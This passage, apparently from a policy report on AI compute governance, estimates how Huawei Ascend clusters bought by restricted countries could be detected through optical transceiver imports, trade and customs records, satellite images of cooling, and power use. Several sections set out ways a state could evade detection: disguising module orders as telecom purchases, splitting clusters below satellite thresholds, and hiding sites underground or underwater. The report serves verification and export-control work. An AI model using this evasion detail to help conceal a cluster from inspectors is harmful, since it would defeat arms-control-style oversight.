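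Malaysia also came back to Huawei, and in September 2026 it was leaning towards the 910C for a government cloud with a budget of 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. Two months later Washington offered $50 million towards the same project, in which American companies might take part. Malaysia will still choose the suppliers itself, according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*.

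Huawei may already have exported some chips. Xu said in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full international expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. He also said it supplied limited volumes to some countries, which he did not name. A month earlier, Stan had written that a sale to Egypt would be the first confirmed Ascend export. If Xu meant chips and not cloud services, Huawei has customers abroad whom outsiders have not identified.

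All the known offers became public through a speech by Teo or through Bloomberg's reporters, who spoke to insiders and read documents from the Egyptian bid. Tracking optical modules would have been a poor way to detect a deal of that size. Egypt's 2,008 chips would need about 8,000 to 24,000 modules, assuming four to twelve 400G modules per chip, depending on how much copper Huawei used.

### Buying 26 complete supernodes

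A restricted country that wanted about 10,000 Ascend 910C chips would need 26 CloudMatrix 384 supernodes, which together have 9,984 chips, 7,600 H100e of computing power and about 180,000 optical modules. At China Research Collective's estimate of $18 to 23 million per supernode, they would cost $470 to 600 million. Malaysia's whole budget falls in that range, so a medium-sized government could afford such a cluster.

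If Huawei delivered the complete system, the optical modules would ship with the chips. The shipment would be 416 racks plus the scale-out switches. The modules would cost at most $36 million, or 6% to 8% of the total.

The delivery papers would also list the Ascend chips, so counting the optical modules would help only if the seller had lied about the rest of the shipment. Ten thousand chips in ordinary servers need about 40,000 modules, so an inspector who found 180,000 would know that the buyer was getting supernodes.

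Several records would show the sale:

- Huawei's contract and its export declaration in China
- the shipping documents and the importer's customs declaration
- a payment of around half a billion dollars
- visas and travel bookings for the engineers who install the machines

Outsiders would have trouble getting most of these. If the goods went straight from China to Iran, only those two countries' customs services would handle them. Iran's government would be hiding the cluster, and China's would have little reason to expose a Huawei sale. Outsiders would have a better chance if the racks passed through a port in a third country or the payment went through a foreign bank.

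### Buying the optics separately

The argument depends on the buyer ordering the transceivers separately, which is unlikely for the scale-up network. CloudMatrix 384 works only with Huawei's Unified Bus (UB) switches, and if Huawei is willing to supply the chips and switches, it can also supply its own StarryLink modules.

The scale-out network uses standard Ethernet, so it is easier to buy elsewhere. It accounts for 1,536 modules per supernode, or about 40,000 across all 26 supernodes. The other 140,000 would still arrive with Huawei's racks.

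A country could also buy ordinary eight-chip servers with the 910B, the chip Huawei offered abroad in 2025, and connect them with equipment from other companies. At four modules per chip, 10,000 chips would again need about 40,000 modules. This cluster would have about half the computing power of the 26 supernodes, since a 910B is about as fast as one of the 910C's two dies.

Either way, about 40,000 modules would cross the border separately, the same number that 10,000 Nvidia H100s need. The scale-up modules, which distinguish CloudMatrix 384, would most likely arrive in Huawei's own shipment.

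The country might still order all 180,000 modules separately, either because Huawei left out the optics to keep its name off some of the paperwork or because the country obtained used supernodes without them. That order would be only about 0.2% of a year's world shipments of fast modules.

If the buyer's country normally imported 50,000 optical modules of 400G or faster each year, an order of 180,000 would equal more than three and a half years of imports. That many modules would be enough for 45,000 H100s in ordinary clusters. A government that had declared no large AI data centre would find such an order hard to explain.

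Once the system had been imported, its roughly 720 replacement modules a year would give observers little evidence of it, because a technician could order them along with parts for any other data centre.

### Telephone companies as cover

Whether anyone noticed the order would depend on how detailed the trade records were. Transceivers may share a trade category with switches and routers. If a country imported $1 billion of such equipment a year, the modules would add less than 4%, well within normal variation. Some governments also publish less trade data than they used to. Russia stopped publishing detailed figures in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so analysts have had to rely on its trading partners' data.

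Records of individual shipments would be more useful if they gave the speed and reach of the modules. The number alone could mislead an analyst, because phone networks also use optical modules in bulk. If an operator fitted six modules to each mobile base station, 30,000 base stations would need as many modules as the 26 supernodes. But at 25 gigabits per second each, those modules would have a sixteenth of the cluster's optical capacity.

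A buyer who expected checks could disguise the order. The short-reach SR8 modules in CloudMatrix 384's cabling plan would look odd in a telephone network, but longer-reach FR4 modules also work in the supernode. The buyer could pay more for those and say they were for links between telephone exchanges. Three phone companies could each order 2,500 a month for two years, for a total of 180,000. The buyer could also lie on the shipping documents, as Syria did with its barite.

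Treaty inspectors could test the story by asking the phone company to show them the modules in use. A company with 180,000 modules of 400G would have to show 90,000 working links, and a small country's telephone network has no use for that many. Without a treaty, nobody could demand to see the modules.

### Smuggled and rented computing power

A restricted country can also get computing power by smuggling in Nvidia chips, which need far fewer optical modules than Huawei's system. To match the 26 supernodes, it would need about 7,600 H100s with 30,000 modules, or about 3,000 Blackwells with the equivalent of 24,000. Copper cables between the servers and the first switches would reduce both module counts.

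Smuggling investigators track the chips and the companies that handle them. On 24 November 2026 the US blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing a "significant risk" that they were helping to divert advanced hardware to unauthorised users, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Neither measure depends on counting transceivers, which is a much less direct way to trace GPUs than checking import records.

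Renting computing power abroad leaves no optical hardware to detect in the customer's country, because the equipment stays in someone else's data centre. Chinese companies have done this on a large scale. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access to Nvidia chips abroad supplied 24% of China's AI computing power. Many of those data centres are in Malaysia, and their transceivers look like those of any other cloud company.

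The November rule is meant to close this route. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a US licence to use controlled chips for customers from 22 countries, including Russia and Iran, if it provides them with more computing power than a set limit, which The Vanguard USA puts at about 750 H100s. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes an exception for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers.

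Renting as much computing power as the 26 supernodes provide would be about ten times the limit. A customer could stay below the limit at each site by spreading the work over ten or more data centres, but could not legally use them for a single training run without a licence, because the rule adds together data centres that are linked to share work.

The rule also creates a better record than transceiver sales do, because its records identify a data centre's customers, while sales records identify at most the company that bought the optical modules. Exporters must keep evidence that a foreign data centre has checked who owns its customers, and must treat a refusal to provide it as a warning sign, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

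Huawei's own cloud would be harder to monitor. The company opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to overseas customers on 30 November 2026 (TechNode, 2026, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*). If it serves them from data centres in China, no chips or modules cross the customer's border, and the customer records stay with Huawei. Huawei could also put the chips nearer its customers. The head of its Latin American cloud business said in June that the company was studying this for the region but gave no timeline (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). If Huawei did this, the optics would go to a Huawei data centre as part of its own equipment.

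The table compares ways of getting about 7,600 H100e.

| Route | 400G-equivalent modules entering the country | How they arrive | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 supernodes, all from Huawei | 180,000 | With the chips | Huawei's delivery papers |
| 26 supernodes, with the scale-out network from other sellers | 180,000 | 140,000 with the chips and 40,000 separately | Huawei's delivery papers |
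| 26 supernodes, with all the optics from other sellers | 180,000 | Separately | Shipment records that give speed and reach |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 24,000 to 30,000 | Separately or inside servers | Records of the chips and the brokers |
| Rented Nvidia chips abroad | None | – | The data centre's checks on its customers |
| Rented Ascends in China | None | – | Huawei's customer records |

Renting has a serious drawback for a government with something to hide, since the owner of the machines can cut off its access. Data centres that already rent large amounts of Nvidia capacity to Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop those customers. A government that wanted computing power nobody abroad could switch off would still have a reason to import the hardware.

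## Power use and buildings as the other visible sign

A government that imports the hardware also has to house, power and cool it, all of which is harder with weaker chips. CloudMatrix 384 uses more than twice as much power as a Blackwell system for the same arithmetic, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. The equipment that removes the heat sits on the roof or beside the building and is visible in commercial satellite images, so people may detect a cluster from its power use before they detect its optical links.

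The best public test is Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI has followed from the first land clearing.

### Measuring Horinger from orbit

Horinger was publicly known from the start. According to Epoch AI, builders began clearing the land on 8 October 2023, after an official ceremony. The images therefore show how well outsiders can measure a known site, which is easier than finding a hidden one.

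Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, start with the cooling equipment. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the North zone, one roof has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another has no visible cooling at all. The roofs in the South zone have many more units. Cottier and Bye exclude the North zone because modern AI servers, which can be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, would need more cooling. From the type, size and number of cooling units on the four remaining buildings, they estimate that the units can remove 286 megawatts of heat, which is also the most power the computers inside could use.

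The next step is to work out which buildings are running. A satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan blade leaves coloured "ghosts" in the picture. Epoch AI found them on Building 1 in June 2025, Building 4 in May 2026 and Building 5 in August 2026. In March 2026 water vapour was rising from Building 1's cooling towers. Building 4 had its towers by then but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it as fully operational. By May cars were parked outside.

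TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's estimates of power from cooling equipment can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. Epoch AI therefore checked the Horinger figure against the site's 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Both are within 20% of the cooling estimate, so it is unlikely to be off by a factor of two. But all three figures measure how much power the site could use, and owners often install more capacity than they need.

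### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI assumed that 76% of the racks were in use, the reported rate for the Horinger area. This reduces the 286 megawatts to about 216, including 170 for the three buildings running in August. The images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI used its own estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were available four months before each building opened. The result is 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

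| Claim about Horinger | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Four buildings can cool 286 megawatts of computers | Satellite images and a cooling model |
| Three of them were running by August 2026 | Satellite images |
| The site has "hypernode" servers for large models | Huawei's documents |
| 76% of the racks are in use | A reported rate for the whole area |
| The fourth building will open around December 2026 | A local government announcement, plus three months for fitting out |
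| A fifth will hold up to 100,000 Ascend 950 cards | Reports about the project |
| The number and type of chips | Epoch AI's sales estimates |

Epoch AI does not list purchases of optics among its methods, and neither of its two checks involves them. Yet a count of the modules would have shown how Huawei connected the chips, which the images cannot show. In ordinary eight-chip servers, the 113,000 chips would need about 450,000 400G modules, roughly a quarter of the 1.9 million estimated earlier for CloudMatrix supernodes. But Huawei, which owns the chips, is probably the only company with that count.

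People who know about a project can reveal it sooner than images or optics. In September 2026, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the plan, that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia. That would be about 80,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has now. The schedule still depended on how many chips Huawei could make.

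### Power per unit of computing

Horinger's 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100e work out to 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Teague and colleagues allow 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, including switches and other overheads, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Ascend chips therefore need about 1.4 to 1.6 times as much power as H100s for the same rated computing.

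Nobody outside Huawei has metered the site, so the figure of 2.1 kilowatts per H100e mostly reflects Epoch AI's assumptions about the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives estimates of 123,000 H100e and 221 megawatts for another campus that also uses the 910C, or 1.8 kilowatts per H100e. SemiAnalysis's figures for CloudMatrix 384 come to 1.9.

The gap is much wider in optics, where CloudMatrix 384 needs about six times as many transceivers per H100e as an H100 cluster. By that comparison, optics should be the clearer sign. However, they are harder to observe, because outsiders can buy satellite images but not Huawei's delivery records.

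### How small a site can satellites show?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that analysts can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts from satellite images. They rely on a classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are little evidence for where the limit lies, and it could be well below 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimate relies on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

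Cooling equipment also gives a physical reason to expect a limit in this range. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where such equipment looks odd. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 1-megawatt cluster can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

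Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with 10,000 H100e, or 1 kilowatt per H100e, which is low even for H100s. The table uses the power figures above and those given earlier for Blackwell, Rubin and the Atlas 950.

| Chips | Kilowatts per H100e | H100e in a 10-megawatt site | Sites of 10 megawatts needed for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 0.4 | 25,000 | 4 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 0.8 | 12,500 | 8 |
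| Nvidia H100 | 1.3 | 7,700 | 13 |
| Ascend 910C, as at Horinger | 2.1 | 4,800 | 21 |
| Ascend 950 in Atlas 950 cabinets | 3.4 | 2,900 | 34 |

An Ascend 910C site thus becomes visible at roughly 5,000 H100e, and one using the newer Ascend 950 at about 3,000. A country that smuggled in Blackwells could fit 2.6 times as much computing power as an Ascend user into a building of the same size before the site became visible.

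A 10-megawatt Ascend site would contain about 16 CloudMatrix supernodes, with about 110,000 transceivers in total. Huawei could already hide more than twice that many transceivers inside China.

But finding a data centre in a large country and learning what it does is harder than recognising one in a picture. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 data centre facilities in China with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts. The average facility is therefore well above 10 megawatts, and an AI cluster could pass as an ordinary data centre. Cooling density helped at Horinger because analysts could compare otherwise similar buildings in neighbouring zones, but elsewhere they may have nothing to compare a building with.

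Researchers using public sources have located only part of the world's computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI's catalogue covers 15% of advanced AI chips, though it includes only large sites. TechSpot gives 15% as the share at sites nobody has located, probably a misreading of the same figure. Horinger and Ulanqab together have about 204,000 H100 equivalents, or 7% of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates for China. That estimate includes chips rented abroad, and ChinaTalk considers it accurate only to within a factor of ten.

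### Splitting a cluster

The simplest way to stay below the threshold is to build several small sites. Scher and Thiergart give a 5,000-chip site as an example of one that could join others in one large training run. At Horinger's figure of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 5,000 Ascends would use about 7.5 megawatts, which is under the threshold. Reaching 100,000 H100e would take about 26 such sites.

The hardware for such sites is already on the market. Huawei sells a prefabricated data centre that occupies a 974-square-metre building and supplies 1,744 kilowatts to computing equipment, enough for three CloudMatrix supernodes. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would need about 120 of these, each with a site, a power connection and technicians, so the owner would reduce the risk of detection by satellite but increase the risk that someone reveals the project. More efficient chips would make this much easier,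 since an equivalent cluster of Blackwells would need fewer than 50 of these data centres.

### Disguising the power use

Inspectors could also look for a cluster in electricity records, but national statistics would not reveal one. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. Horinger's 170 megawatts come to about 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or about one part in 7,000 of that total.

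A local utility would notice a new customer of that size. Its records would show a load that barely changes between day and night, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The average mine's 75 megawatts could power Ascend chips equivalent to about 36,000 H100s, and its owner could replace the mining machines with AI chips without changing the electricity bill. Detection would also require the utility to share its records, which a state hiding a cluster would not allow.

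Private generation keeps part of the load out of those records. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports that the Chinese company Envision is building a campus called Galaxy in Ulanqab with its own wind farms and batteries. The wind farms have a capacity of 420 megawatts and should supply over 60% of the electricity for the first two phases, which will use 240 megawatts. Grid figures would then understate the campus's electricity use by more than half. However, the wind turbines are far easier to see from above than cooling towers.

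Galaxy also has no central chiller plant, because its liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop. The heat still has to leave the site, but an analyst whose model relies on rows of chillers would have to adapt it.

A crowded area also provides cover. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) cites a local report of nearly 30,000 construction workers on 22 data centre projects in the zone around Galaxy, so one more building there would not stand out. But that averages almost 1,400 workers per project, and any of them could describe what they built.

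### Underground and underwater

Teague and colleagues point out that deliveries and staff would attract no attention at a cluster disguised as an ordinary industrial building. Builders of an underground site could pass the digging off as mining, and technicians could still walk in to make repairs.

Weaker chips need a larger underground cavity and produce more heat for the same computing power. Tom's Hardware puts the floor area of Huawei's largest planned Atlas 950 cluster at about 64,000 square metres, not counting power rooms and cooling. The cluster is rated at 524 exaflops (524 billion billion 8-bit operations per second), or about 265,000 H100e. At the same density, 100,000 H100e would need 24,000 square metres, about three and a half football pitches. The operators would also have to bring about 340 megawatts of heat to the surface, compared with 150 megawatts for H100s.

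Waste heat is much harder to detect at sea. Teague and colleagues calculate that a current of 0.17 metres per second would keep 200 megawatts of waste heat from warming the surface by more than 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. A 100,000-H100e cluster of Ascend 910Cs would produce about 210 megawatts, so the chips' inefficiency would hardly make its heat easier to detect. A sensor could pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only from within 5 to 20 kilometres, and ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

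Repairs are the main obstacle to running a cluster underwater, and Huawei's design would need more of them because it uses more optical transceivers. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Microsoft's sealed underwater capsule, which ran off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, cut server failures to an eighth of the usual rate, but Teague and colleagues do not expect the dry nitrogen inside to prevent optical failures. They assume capsules of 2 megawatts, so the Ascend cluster would need about 105. At Huawei's published failure rate, each capsule would lose about 90 transceivers a year, compared with about 20 for a capsule of H100s. Nobody could replace them without raising the capsule, so the operator would have to buy and install many spare links.

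No one has built anything close to this size. The largest underwater project that Teague and colleagues describe, off Shanghai, was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026 and is not fully submerged.

### Do the fibre links keep the racks together?

CloudMatrix 384's short links only weakly limit how a large cluster can be split between buildings. The 100-metre reach of its SR8 modules keeps a supernode's 16 racks fairly close together, but one supernode uses only about 0.56 megawatts, a small fraction of the satellite threshold. The scale-out network can use modules with a longer reach, so the supernodes can be in different buildings.

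With the two-kilometre FR4 modules, an operator might even divide a single supernode. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre. If the switching racks sat between two halves of the nodes, each a kilometre away, a message between the halves would take an extra 10 microseconds each way. A small read from a node in the other half would take about 22 microseconds, up from 1.9. The exchange of data between experts would slow down proportionally much less, because it already takes about 300 microseconds per layer and the two trips would add only 20. But Huawei designed the switches for a single row of racks, and they may not have enough memory to buffer data in transit over such distances.

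Larger supernodes are harder to hide. A full-size Atlas 950 has 128 compute cabinets that use about 100 kilowatts each, or 12.8 megawatts in total, so a single machine would exceed the satellite threshold. The 1,024-chip version that Huawei showed in July 2026 would use about 1.6 megawatts, which is easy to hide.

### Where purchases of optics could help

Images usually give an earlier warning than purchases. At Horinger, 20 months passed between the first land clearing and the first running building, and Huawei needed the transceivers only near the end. A cluster in an existing factory or mine would not give this early warning, so the deliveries might be the first sign of it. An order for 100,000 short-reach modules would be very unusual for a smelter, but people outside the country would notice only if they could see the delivery address.

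The two methods complement each other best in a country that imports its hardware. The 26 supernodes in the previous section would use about 14.5 megawatts. At a single site, they would exceed the satellite threshold, while Blackwells with the same computing power would use about 6 megawatts and stay below it. If the government split the supernodes between two sites, each site would use a little over 7 megawatts and could look like an ordinary commercial building, but the country would still have to import 180,000 modules.
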